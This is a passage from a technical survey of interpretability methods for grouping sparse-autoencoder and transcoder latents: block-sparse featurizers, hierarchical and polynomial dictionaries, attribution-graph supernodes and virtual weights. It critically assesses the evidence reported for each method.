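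Fel and colleagues also trained blocks on SDXL, an image generator. When they fixed the value of a block for pretzels or hats while the model was drawing that object, the picture changed with the value they chose. The block therefore affects what SDXL does next, but the evidence consists of example pictures, without a measured comparison with other groups of directions.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the design on 128 artificial features, half straight lines and half curved shapes. Blocks recovered 77% of the variation, while single latents of an ordinary SAE recovered 36%. Grouping those latents by firing statistics raised their recovery to as much as 65%. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped latents fell to 59% at best, while the blocks stayed at 77%. Grouping after training relies on which latents fire together,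 so it can merge features that merely co-occur.

Some shapes still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and which shapes split varied with the random seed. The two blocks started to learn the same shape at about the same time, then gradually came to cover different dimensions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also makes the point that a block with room for a concept won't necessarily learn it, and explores using labelled objects as a guide.

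Choosing the block size is a harder problem, because it must be set before training and real features differ in dimension. Jerpelea and Ananthram found as many as three separate one-dimensional features in one three-dimensional block. Using more dimensions of an active block adds no penalty, so training fills spare dimensions with whatever reduces the error. Two directions in one block may therefore be unrelated, and it would make sense to run the tests for independent parts and mixtures on every learned block.

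Mixing block sizes didn't help. Larger blocks tended to have larger norms, so the selection rule favoured them, and correcting for size made the rule favour small blocks instead.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also switched off blocks in real image models. Doing so affected the features those blocks represented, but the researchers usually had to switch off several blocks at once to see the effect, because most features were spread across more than one.

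### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit language less well than images. Dalili and Mahdavi tried it on language models anyway, with a design they call SASA. It adds a penalty to the selection rule above:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

Here $E_g$ is the block's part of the encoder, so $p_g(x) = E_g x$. The last term adds up the singular values of the block's whole map from input to output, which measure how strongly the block uses each dimension. This penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions, so the chosen block size acts more like an upper limit. It is only partly effective, since in artificial data, blocks matched to one-dimensional features still used about 4.2 dimensions, down from 7.1 without the penalty.

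Dalili and Mahdavi proved that their design can recover a feature exactly under ideal conditions. They assumed that the activations contain a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the blocks are large enough, one block is active at a time, and the penalty is not too strong. Under these conditions, every best solution assigns the whole feature to one block, whose map covers exactly the feature's dimensions. Real activations contain many features and noise, and training can miss the best solution, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained block holds one whole feature.

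Their tests on GPT-2 used 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 active per token, and compared them with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same number of directions:

| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved prediction quality | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first-letter test | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, ten families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying a family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
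| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA had less absorption, where specialised latents take over from general ones, but its prediction quality was slightly lower and its blocks were harder to describe in words. The researchers also measured how well a dictionary identifies the members of a family, such as weekdays. They chose one block that detected the family and tested whether they could tell from its six numbers which weekday the text mentioned. For ordinary SAEs, they allowed up to six latents.

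That comparison may make the blocks look better than they are. The researchers picked the latents that best detected the family as a whole, so a latent that fires only on Tuesdays would score badly even though it identifies Tuesday perfectly. The family absorption scores also count a block's whole contribution but count only single latents for the SAEs. Block size affected these scores too, with average family absorption rising to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary SAE, when blocks had two latents instead of six.

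Even a good block may not match one concept. In GPT-2, a single block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. A token normally names only one of these, so the block could be closer to a mixture than to one irreducible feature. In Mistral 7B, eight blocks responded to month names, with two accounting for 67% of the activity. The ordinary SAE split month names much further, across 77 latents, and the 12 main ones accounted for 28% of the activity.

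Dalili and Mahdavi also tested the blocks by intervening on Mistral 7B's activations. On one set of prompts, the model gave months a total probability of 86.1% as the next word. Removing the part of the activation that lay in the month block's directions reduced this to 40.9%. Removing the weekday block similarly reduced the probability of weekdays from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other blocks or random directions had almost no effect. On other prompts, pushing the activation strongly along the month block's directions raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 78.7%.

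These blocks affect later computation, but the researchers removed or added each block as a whole, so the results don't show whether its dimensions depend on one another. The probability remaining after removal suggests that the model also carries calendar information elsewhere.

### Parents and children

Blocks treat all their directions alike, but some concepts are special cases of others. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built a dictionary for these. It starts with an ordinary SAE whose latents serve as parents, and gives each parent a small SAE of its own:

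$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{active parents}} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

For each active parent $j$, the dictionary adds the parent's direction $d_j$, scaled by its activation $z_j$. The matrix $V_j$ then reduces the model's activation vector to a few dimensions, the small SAE selects one child, and $U_j$ maps the result back to a full-sized vector. For example, the dictionary represents a corgi as the direction for "dog" plus a correction for "corgi, given that it's a dog". One parent in the trained dictionary responds to marriage and has children for divorce and engagement.

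The researchers must fix the shape of the tree in advance. Theirs has two levels, with either 16 or 64 children for every parent and one active child at a time. But concepts don't all have the same number of special cases, and some have more than one natural parent. Stanford could belong under the Bay Area, as it does in one of their examples, or under universities.

On Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical dictionary reconstructed activations better and showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE with as many latents as the dictionary had parents. Its active latents also overlapped more when the same sentence appeared in different languages. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of English sentences with the eight strongest on the last token of their French translations. On average, 8.4 of the 16 didn't match, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

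A child can fire only if its parent does, so its overlap coefficient with the parent is 1 by design. This guarantees the co-activation that O'Neill and colleagues used as evidence for feature families, even when a parent and child have unrelated meanings. The examples suggest that many of the families are sensible, but reconstruction, absorption and agreement across languages measure the dictionary as a whole. Showing that a family matters to later computation would require changing a parent and its children, separately and together, and measuring the effect on the model's output.

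### Products of latents

Every dictionary so far adds up the contributions of its active parts. PolySAE, which Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, also has contributions that depend on combinations. It keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the decoder to

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, q_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, r_{ijk}$$

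The product $z_i z_j$ is zero unless both latents are active, so the direction $q_{ij}$ contributes only when they are active together. In the six-latent example, latents E and F have no effect alone, and their joint effect has this form. In GPT-2, for example, a latent for "star" and a latent for "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks", whose meaning isn't the sum of the two.

A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate $q_{ij}$ for each, so PolySAE builds all the $q_{ij}$ from a small set of shared patterns, typically 64. The researchers have to choose the number of patterns and the highest order of interaction, which is three here.

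Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the learned interactions merely reflect how often latents co-occur. For pairs of latents in GPT-2 small, the size of the interaction term had a correlation of 0.06 with how often both latents were active over a million texts. For ordinary SAE latents, the covariance between activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the latents co-occurred.

The correlation of 0.06 is good evidence that the interaction terms don't just reflect which latents fire together. The 0.82 figure adds little, because covariance is calculated from the same joint activations. A low correlation also doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, since random weights would produce one too. Many pairs may have an interaction term only because they share patterns with other pairs.

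GPT-4o mini rated how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the combined meaning of their two latents, and scored 12% of them above 0.9. Rating random pairs the same way would help show how much of that 12% comes from the interactions.

Even with the extra terms, PolySAE had a lower reconstruction error than the matching ordinary SAE in only three of 12 comparisons across four language models. Its design also restricts the ordinary terms, which may have offset some of the benefit of the extra ones. However, its single latents were better at detecting labelled properties, such as a text's language or topic, by about 8 percentage points on average.

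To test for an effect on the model, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. For example, when they added PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" to a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the model named Keystone XL. With an ordinary SAE's directions, it named the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better for 21 of the 27 concepts.

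But the vector they added was $a_i + a_j$, the sum of the two individual directions without the interaction term $q_{ij}$, so the result is evidence that PolySAE learns better individual directions. A direct test of the interaction would compare the effect of adding $a_i + a_j + q_{ij}$ with that of adding $a_i + a_j$. However, $q_{ij}$ only describes how two latents combine in one layer's activations, while behavioural tests can also measure interactions that arise in later layers.

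## Grouping the nodes of a circuit by shared role

Blocks, hierarchies and products of latents all group directions by patterns in a model's activations. In circuit tracing, researchers instead take one prompt, work out which latents contributed to the model's next token and through which paths, and merge the latents that made the same contribution. This is the most direct way to apply the criterion of shared role, but it covers only one prompt at a time.

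### Building an attribution graph

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the method's forerunner, the sparse feature circuit, in 2024. They connected SAE latents from all the layers of a model and used gradients to estimate how much each latent matters to a result, such as whether the model picks a verb that agrees with its subject. Arora and colleagues later found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on that task.

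SAE latents only describe activations, so a link between two of them may run through an MLP, where effects change with the input. Attribution graphs avoid this by using transcoder latents, which replace the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs from cross-layer transcoders.

A model with its MLPs replaced in this way often predicts a different next token from the original. For a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers and the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. On that prompt, the replacement then exactly matches the original model's activations and output. The error terms guarantee this match whatever the latents do, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

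With these parts fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold. The weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input, counting every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Paths through a third latent don't count, since they appear in the graph as separate edges. A latent's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Besides latents, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the transcoder's errors, and for the logits, which are the model's scores for possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities.

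Suppose three latents on one word have activations of 4, 2 and 1, and their weights to a later latent are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The edges are then 2, 1 and 1, and the later latent receives 4. If its threshold is 2.5, it stays on at 3 when we remove the second or third latent, but switches off when we remove the first. Its activation falls by 4, 1 and 1 when we remove the latents separately, which adds up to 6, but by only 4 when we remove all three. The edges add up to the total input, but they don't predict the effect of removing latents. Three latents that feed the same target in the same way can therefore still interact.

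### Why hundreds of nodes remain

The full graph is too large to read. Each latent gets a separate node at every token where it is active. The largest transcoders averaged 88 active latents per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating each node's total influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

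$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

For example, a latent that supplies half the input of a second latent, which supplies a fifth of the input to the answer's logit, has an influence of 0.1 along that path. The researchers keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence, then prune the edges between them. Because the calculation ignores signs, a latent that works against the answer can be kept as easily as one that supports it.

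Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten, but hundreds often remain, along with tens of thousands of edges. Stricter pruning leaves more of the computation unexplained. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that the remaining latents and tokens supplied 87% of the input to its nodes, weighted by importance. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

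Many of the remaining nodes nearly duplicate one another. Some are specialised versions of one general feature, like the latents for "during". Others repeat the same feature in successive layers. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", cross-layer latents collapsed the seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents into the first layer.

In a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, after which latents for the city and the country reinforced each other from layer to layer. Collapsing these interactions made the graph shorter and easier to read. But if the original model also has them, the shorter graph leaves out the mutual dependence that would make the two sets of latents an integrated group.

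### Supernodes made by hand

Grouping shrinks a graph without discarding more nodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand, without a single rule. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they merged latents that fired in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens, or had similar incoming and outgoing edges. In general, they wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. If one member raised a later latent's activation and another lowered it, the two effects would partly cancel in the combined edge, which would hide both.

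One example is the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The three "Digital" latents are merged because they have the same targets, and they feed a group of latents that promote a D in the right position. "Analytics" and "Group" have similar paths, and the paths meet in latents that promote "DA" and then "DAG".

The members of a supernode can have less in common than the three "Digital" latents do. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completed with "basketball", the researchers put latents for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities into one supernode. They also included a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Grouping by similarity would probably leave this latent out, but on this prompt it contributes to the same path as the others.

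Ameisen and colleagues tested the groups in the original model by reversing the sign of every activation in a supernode. Suppressing the latents for each word of the acronym also suppressed the latents for that word's initial. The group that promotes "DA" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph. In the basketball example, suppressing either the Michael Jordan group or the group for "sport" greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. This is good evidence that the two groups belong to separate paths.

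The researchers kept attention frozen during the tests, so a direct edge from one latent to another was almost certain to show up as an effect. Results further along a path are more informative, because the effect has to pass through other latents first. The researchers also tried different ranges of layers for each intervention and used the range that reduced the answer's score most.

Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which latents affect which.

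The strength of a group's effect also depends on how many latents it contains. Reversing the group that promotes an A in the second position barely changed the answer's score, but this group had only one latent, while the group for the D had six. Setting the single latent to −5 times its original activation did have an effect. The researchers suppressed all three "Digital" latents together, so the test provides little evidence about whether they are interchangeable. Testing this would require suppressing each one separately and checking whether the same later nodes changed in the same proportions.

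Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form supernodes automatically, by clustering the latents' directions or the edges of the graph, but no method covered all the kinds of grouping they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their own groups were, and left readers to judge. Three methods published in 2026 replace manual grouping with a fixed procedure.

### Grouping by responses to chosen prompts

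Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group the latents in an attribution graph by how they respond to a few related prompts. They start from a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model identifies the prompt's main concepts and writes four or five similarly worded probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers then record where in each probe each latent is most active.

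Fixed rules use this record to assign each latent one of four roles. A latent that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. One that peaks on several related words represents a concept, and one whose activity spreads over the whole probe represents a relationship. The fourth role, "say X", is for latents from layer 7 onwards that peak on function words such as "is" or "the" shortly before a particular content word. Latents with the same role and associated word form a supernode.

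One latent in layer 20 shows why several prompts help. On the Dallas prompt, it activates weakly on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it activates most strongly, at about 63, on the "the" in "the capital city", so the method labels it "say capital". The label is a simplification, because the latent also reaches 26 on the "is" just before "Austin".

The method put 458 of the 1,182 latents in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes. In a version of the graph that people had annotated for Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, five supernodes contained only 21 latents.

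Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping one answer for another. To change a prompt about Chicago into one about Dallas, for example, they would suppress the groups for Chicago, Illinois and Springfield and amplify those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. Attention could change, so these results were less predetermined than those of the suppression tests on the acronym.

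For each swap they tried all seven combinations of the three kinds of group, and searched for a strength that worked if the default failed. As a control, they ran the same kind of search on random latents from the same layers:

| Topic of the prompts | Swaps | Success with supernodes | Success with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
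| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The influence of the latents doesn't explain the success rates. When Birardi and Paulo chose latents only by their influence in the graph and matched the total influence of the supernodes, only 4.2% of the swaps between states and 4.4% of those between books worked.

The preprint reports 44,596 intervention runs in total, while Birardi and Paulo's conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596. The abstract also describes the supernodes as having the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains, which is generous because the method failed on four out of five swaps between painters.

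The swaps are good evidence that the chosen latents carry information about the right state or book, but weaker evidence about how the latents divide into groups. The random latents came from outside every supernode related to the topic, so the control can't show whether latents for Texas and latents for Austin belong in separate groups. Most combinations also amplified latents for the answer itself, and amplifying "say Austin" would be expected to make a model say "Austin". Swapping only the latents for the state would be a stricter test of the intermediate step.

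The comparison with human annotation has a similar problem. Steering toward Dallas from each of the other 49 states succeeded 40 times with the automatic supernodes and 38 times with the human ones. Only the Dallas groups differed, because nobody had annotated the other graphs by hand. The two groupings of the Dallas graph steered the model about equally well despite their very different sizes, so we can't use steering success to decide where the boundary of a group should be.

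### Grouping from written descriptions

Individual automatic descriptions of latents are often unreliable, but a language model can compare many at once. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each latent from the tokens it promotes or suppresses and five passages that activate it. The same model then grouped the descriptions, using the prompt and the three most likely next tokens as context.

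GPT-5 mini first forms groups from the 50 most influential latents, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Its instructions require separate groups for latents that represent a concept and latents that promote saying it. How fine the groups should be depends on the prompt. For the question about Dallas, latents for neighbouring southern states might go into one group, while latents for Texas get their own.

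This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and about 60 cents for one with 585. Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. The graphs came with the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. Researchers can use the library to build, annotate and intervene on graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each group, a language model wrote a summary and was then tested on two tasks. The first was to pick the group's member from ten descriptions of latents, and the second was to find the five passages out of ten that activated a member.

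| Grouping | Finding the member's description | Finding the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test uses. If a person merged latents because they fed the same later node, the resulting groups would score worse, even if they were correct. The second test uses the text that activates the latents, and the two kinds of group score almost equally on it. Neither test measures what the latents do to the output.

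The researchers next used 100 questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. The method found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini failed to group suitable latents that were in the graph, and in the third the graph contained none. Setting the supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

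The steering result shows that these latents matter, but the figure of 97 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 mini presumably learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, and its prompt included both the question and the model's likely answers. However, the instructions require names to come from the descriptions, and GPT-5 mini didn't invent a group for the one graph without suitable latents. A stronger check would pair the Dallas question with latents from the graph for a different city. If GPT-5 mini still reported a Texas group, it would be basing the grouping on the question.

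Instructions can also rule out correct groups. In the first phase, GPT-5 mini must not form groups for grammatical patterns. This rule helps remove clutter from circuits for questions about capitals, but it could also remove the main steps of a circuit for subject-verb agreement.

Descriptions can also confuse a step of a calculation with its result. Ameisen and colleagues found a latent that fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They at first thought it represented sums ending in 5, because such sums often appeared in the text after it fired. Merging this latent, which combines the two digits, with one that represents the result would erase a step of the calculation. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to recover the known structure. The method ignores the latents' layers, positions and edges, any of which might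 have separated the steps.

Patel and colleagues also used their method to search for interesting behaviour. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. A language model chose ten for people to review, and the reviewers considered two interesting. In one, the model under study predicted "Fork" after a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". The graph contained groups for rivers although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when sampled further, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so latents for rivers would help to predict "Fork" even without a plan for the words after it.

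### Grouping by a distance between activation patterns

To form groups, Cao and colleagues represent each latent by the tokens in a corpus on which it is most active, rather than by a written description. They weight each token by its share of the latent's activation over those tokens. They then use optimal transport to measure how far the token weights of one latent would have to move to match those of another.

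Let $z_p$ be the model's activations at token $p$, joined together from all layers. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is

$$D(i, j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\; c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $c(z_p, z_q)$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight from token $p$ to token $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount moved. The amounts must use up all the weight of latent $i$ and reproduce the weights of latent $j$. Suppose one latent has 75% of its weight on a token in a contract and 25% on a token in a statute, while another has these percentages reversed. Half a unit of weight has to move, so if moving one unit between the two tokens costs 1, the distance is 0.5.

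Unlike a comparison of directions, this distance works for latents from different layers. Two latents can be close even if they never fire on the same token, provided the model represents their tokens similarly. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change the distance. However, the distance measures only where latents fire.

To test the method, Cao and colleagues built more than 200 circuits of SAE latents, following the procedure for sparse feature circuits. They reduced each to a preset number of supernodes. A language model then described half the members of a supernode and tried to pick out the other half from a mixture. These are the scores, with 1 as the maximum:

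| Grouping method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 nodes | GPT-2 small, 50 nodes | Gemma 2 2B, 200 nodes | GPT-2 small, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Cosine between directions | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| Straight-line distance between directions | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| Language model | 0.582 | 0.654 | – | – |

Optimal transport had the best score in three of the four columns, but its lead over the next method was only about 0.02. The language model couldn't group the larger circuits because their descriptions didn't fit in its context window. Working in batches, as Patel and colleagues did, would avoid that problem.

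Another test used single-digit addition, where the researchers could plot each latent's activation over all 100 sums. Volunteers compared the matches each method found for a given latent, without knowing which method was which, and ranked optimal transport well above the alternatives. The plots show exactly when a latent fires on these sums, so this test gives stronger evidence than one based on written descriptions that the method can separate similar latents. However, the volunteers compared only when the latents fire, not how they affect the answer.

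Cao and colleagues also looked for groups that recur across circuits. They built several circuits for related tasks, divided each into supernodes, and then clustered latents by how often they shared a supernode. For the task of continuing numbered sequences, one resulting group detects opening brackets and another responds to repeated patterns. One latent in the second group, for example, is active on "03" after an earlier "02".

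Much of the recurrence of groups across circuits follows from the method, so it is weaker evidence of a stable role than it seems. The distance between two latents is computed from the corpus and is the same in every circuit, so two very close latents will tend to share a supernode wherever both appear, regardless of their roles in each circuit. The evidence would be stronger if the grouping had used information specific to each circuit, such as the edges between latents, and the same groups had still emerged.

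### Prompts, labels and attention

Whether nodes share a role depends on the prompt, and the three automatic methods handle this differently. If capitalisation mattered in a prompt, Patel and colleagues' method could separate the three "Digital" latents, because GPT-5 mini is given the question. Birardi and Paulo's method could also separate them if the probes varied the capitals. Cao and colleagues' distances would be the same on every prompt.

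Groups tailored to one prompt are harder to reuse on another. Different "during" latents fire on different prompts, so a supernode that is complete for one prompt may be missing most of the relevant latents on the next. Prompt-independent weights between latents could help with this.

The methods also differ in how much their labels can influence the groups. In probe prompting, a language model chooses the concepts that the probes cover, so latents for a step those concepts omit may end up in the wrong group or in none. With written descriptions, GPT-5 mini has no information about the latents except their labels. Optimal transport forms groups before anyone labels them, but groups that are easy to describe still score better on the main test. A group of unrelated-looking latents that all contribute to one calculation, such as those for Michael Jordan, could score badly.

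Human annotation can't show which method is right. The people who drew the reference graphs chose groups to make particular mechanisms clear, and they left out many latents that the automatic methods include. Agreement with their groups shows that a method can reproduce useful human judgements, but not that the model treats the members of a group alike. Testing that requires intervening on individual members, and Birardi and Paulo's swaps and Deng and colleagues' steering of country clusters both changed whole groups at once.

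Attribution graphs freeze attention, so their edges show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. This limits all the groups that researchers draw from the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents on the letter B but did not show how the model knew that B was correct. The researchers looked elsewhere and found three latents that fire on correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they were crucial. These three may well share a role, but grouping the graph's main nodes would not have revealed it.

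Suppressed latents pose a similar problem, because the graph includes only active latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people and facts suppress other latents that lead the model to say it can't answer. On a question about Michael Jordan, these "can't answer" latents are inactive and therefore missing from the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

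Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining models' mechanisms to research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. The new priorities include inspecting activations to catch unwanted behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning, and finding the causes of such behaviour after it occurs.

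## Grouping by the model's weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the model's weights are the same on every prompt. If the three latents for "Digital" have the same weights to the same later latents, they should play interchangeable roles wherever those connections are used. Groups based on the weights could apply much more widely than a supernode.

### Virtual weights and interference

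A model has no weights that run from one latent to another, but researchers can calculate what such a weight would be. A transcoder latent $i$ writes a direction $d_i$ into the residual stream, and a latent $j$ in a later layer reads along a direction $e_j$. The virtual weight between them is the inner product

$$w_{i \to j} = e_j \cdot d_i$$

If latent $i$ writes (1, 2) and latent $j$ reads (3, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 = 1, so each unit of $i$'s activation adds 1 to $j$'s input. A cross-layer latent writes a separate direction at each layer, so its virtual weight is the sum of the weights from each layer before $j$ reads. Virtual weights cover only the direct path between latents at the same token. The edges of an attribution graph also include paths through attention, which change with the prompt.

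Many virtual weights are side effects of superposition. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, but two layers with 16,000 latents each have 256 million pairs between them, so some pairs overlap far more than that by chance. This interference produces large weights between latents that never fire together, and those weights have no effect on ordinary text.

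Studying a narrow task can reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 addition problems and kept only the latents active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining weights made sense. Latents for one of the numbers being added fed latents for a pair of final digits, which fed latents for the sum. For example, the latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 directly raised the scores of answers ending in 5.

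A more general correction is target-weighted expected residual attribution, which multiplies the virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

$$\tilde{w}_{i \to j} = w_{i \to j}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and the averages run over the tokens of a large corpus. The ratio is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. The corrected weight is therefore the average size of the direct edge that would appear in attribution graphs where the target is active.

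Two invented pairs show how much the correction can change:

| Pair | Virtual weight | Co-activation ratio | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |

The first weight is 200 times the second, but the second pair ranks higher after the correction. The first pair should rank low, because its connection never operates. But the second pair has hardly any connection, and it could outrank pairs with much larger weights that fire together less strongly. The corrected ranking depends heavily on co-activation, so a high rank is only partly evidence from the weights. Researchers could check how much the weights contribute by ranking the same pairs by the ratio alone.

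The ratio also tends to be higher for common sources. If activations are all 0 or 1, it is the share of the target's tokens on which the source is active. In the earlier sample of 10,000 tokens, with the recipe latent as the target, the ratio is 1 for the English latent and 0.6 for the oven latent. If their virtual weights were 0.1 and 0.15, their corrected weights would be 0.1 and 0.09, so the English latent would outrank the oven latent. The overlap coefficient has the same problem.

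The correction can remove suppressive connections entirely. If one latent always switches another off, the two never fire together, so the correction reduces even a virtual weight of −5 to 0, discarding an important connection as interference. This would make it hard to find a group that includes, for example, the latents that suppress "can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What single latents read and write

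Weights can also connect a latent to fixed parts of the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the direction an SAE latent reads with the model's embedding matrix, which gives each input token its starting vector, to see which tokens would tend to activate the latent. They compared the direction it writes with the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token, to see which tokens it promotes. Two further comparisons measure how the latent affects the next attention layer, where it can change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token.

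Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". On the output side, an average of 24% of latents per layer met these criteria in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could meet all three criteria.

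The pattern across layers is more informative, and it changed little with different output-side cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents promoted a coherent set of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Latents that recognised a coherent set of input tokens were common in the early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. In Gemma, the share of semantic latents was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so either comparison probably picks up both kinds of latent. Latents influenced attention most in the middle layers, where their token lists would be least informative.

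To test the output predictions, Liu and Deng removed semantic latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each one with a non-semantic latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and wrote a vector of similar length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing the non-semantic latent did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the non-semantic ones.

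Some effect was almost certain, because a latent that writes in a token's output direction raises that token's score unless later layers cancel the contribution. The test shows that later layers usually don't cancel it, at least on prompts where the latent is very active.

Liu and Deng examined latents one at a time, but researchers could also use these token lists to group them. The many specialised latents that promote "during" should have matching output tokens, but co-activation scores would tend not to link them because they fire on different prompts. This method would work best in late layers and would leave out most latents in the middle of the model. Latents that promote the same word may also do so for different reasons.

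### Splitting the weight matrices

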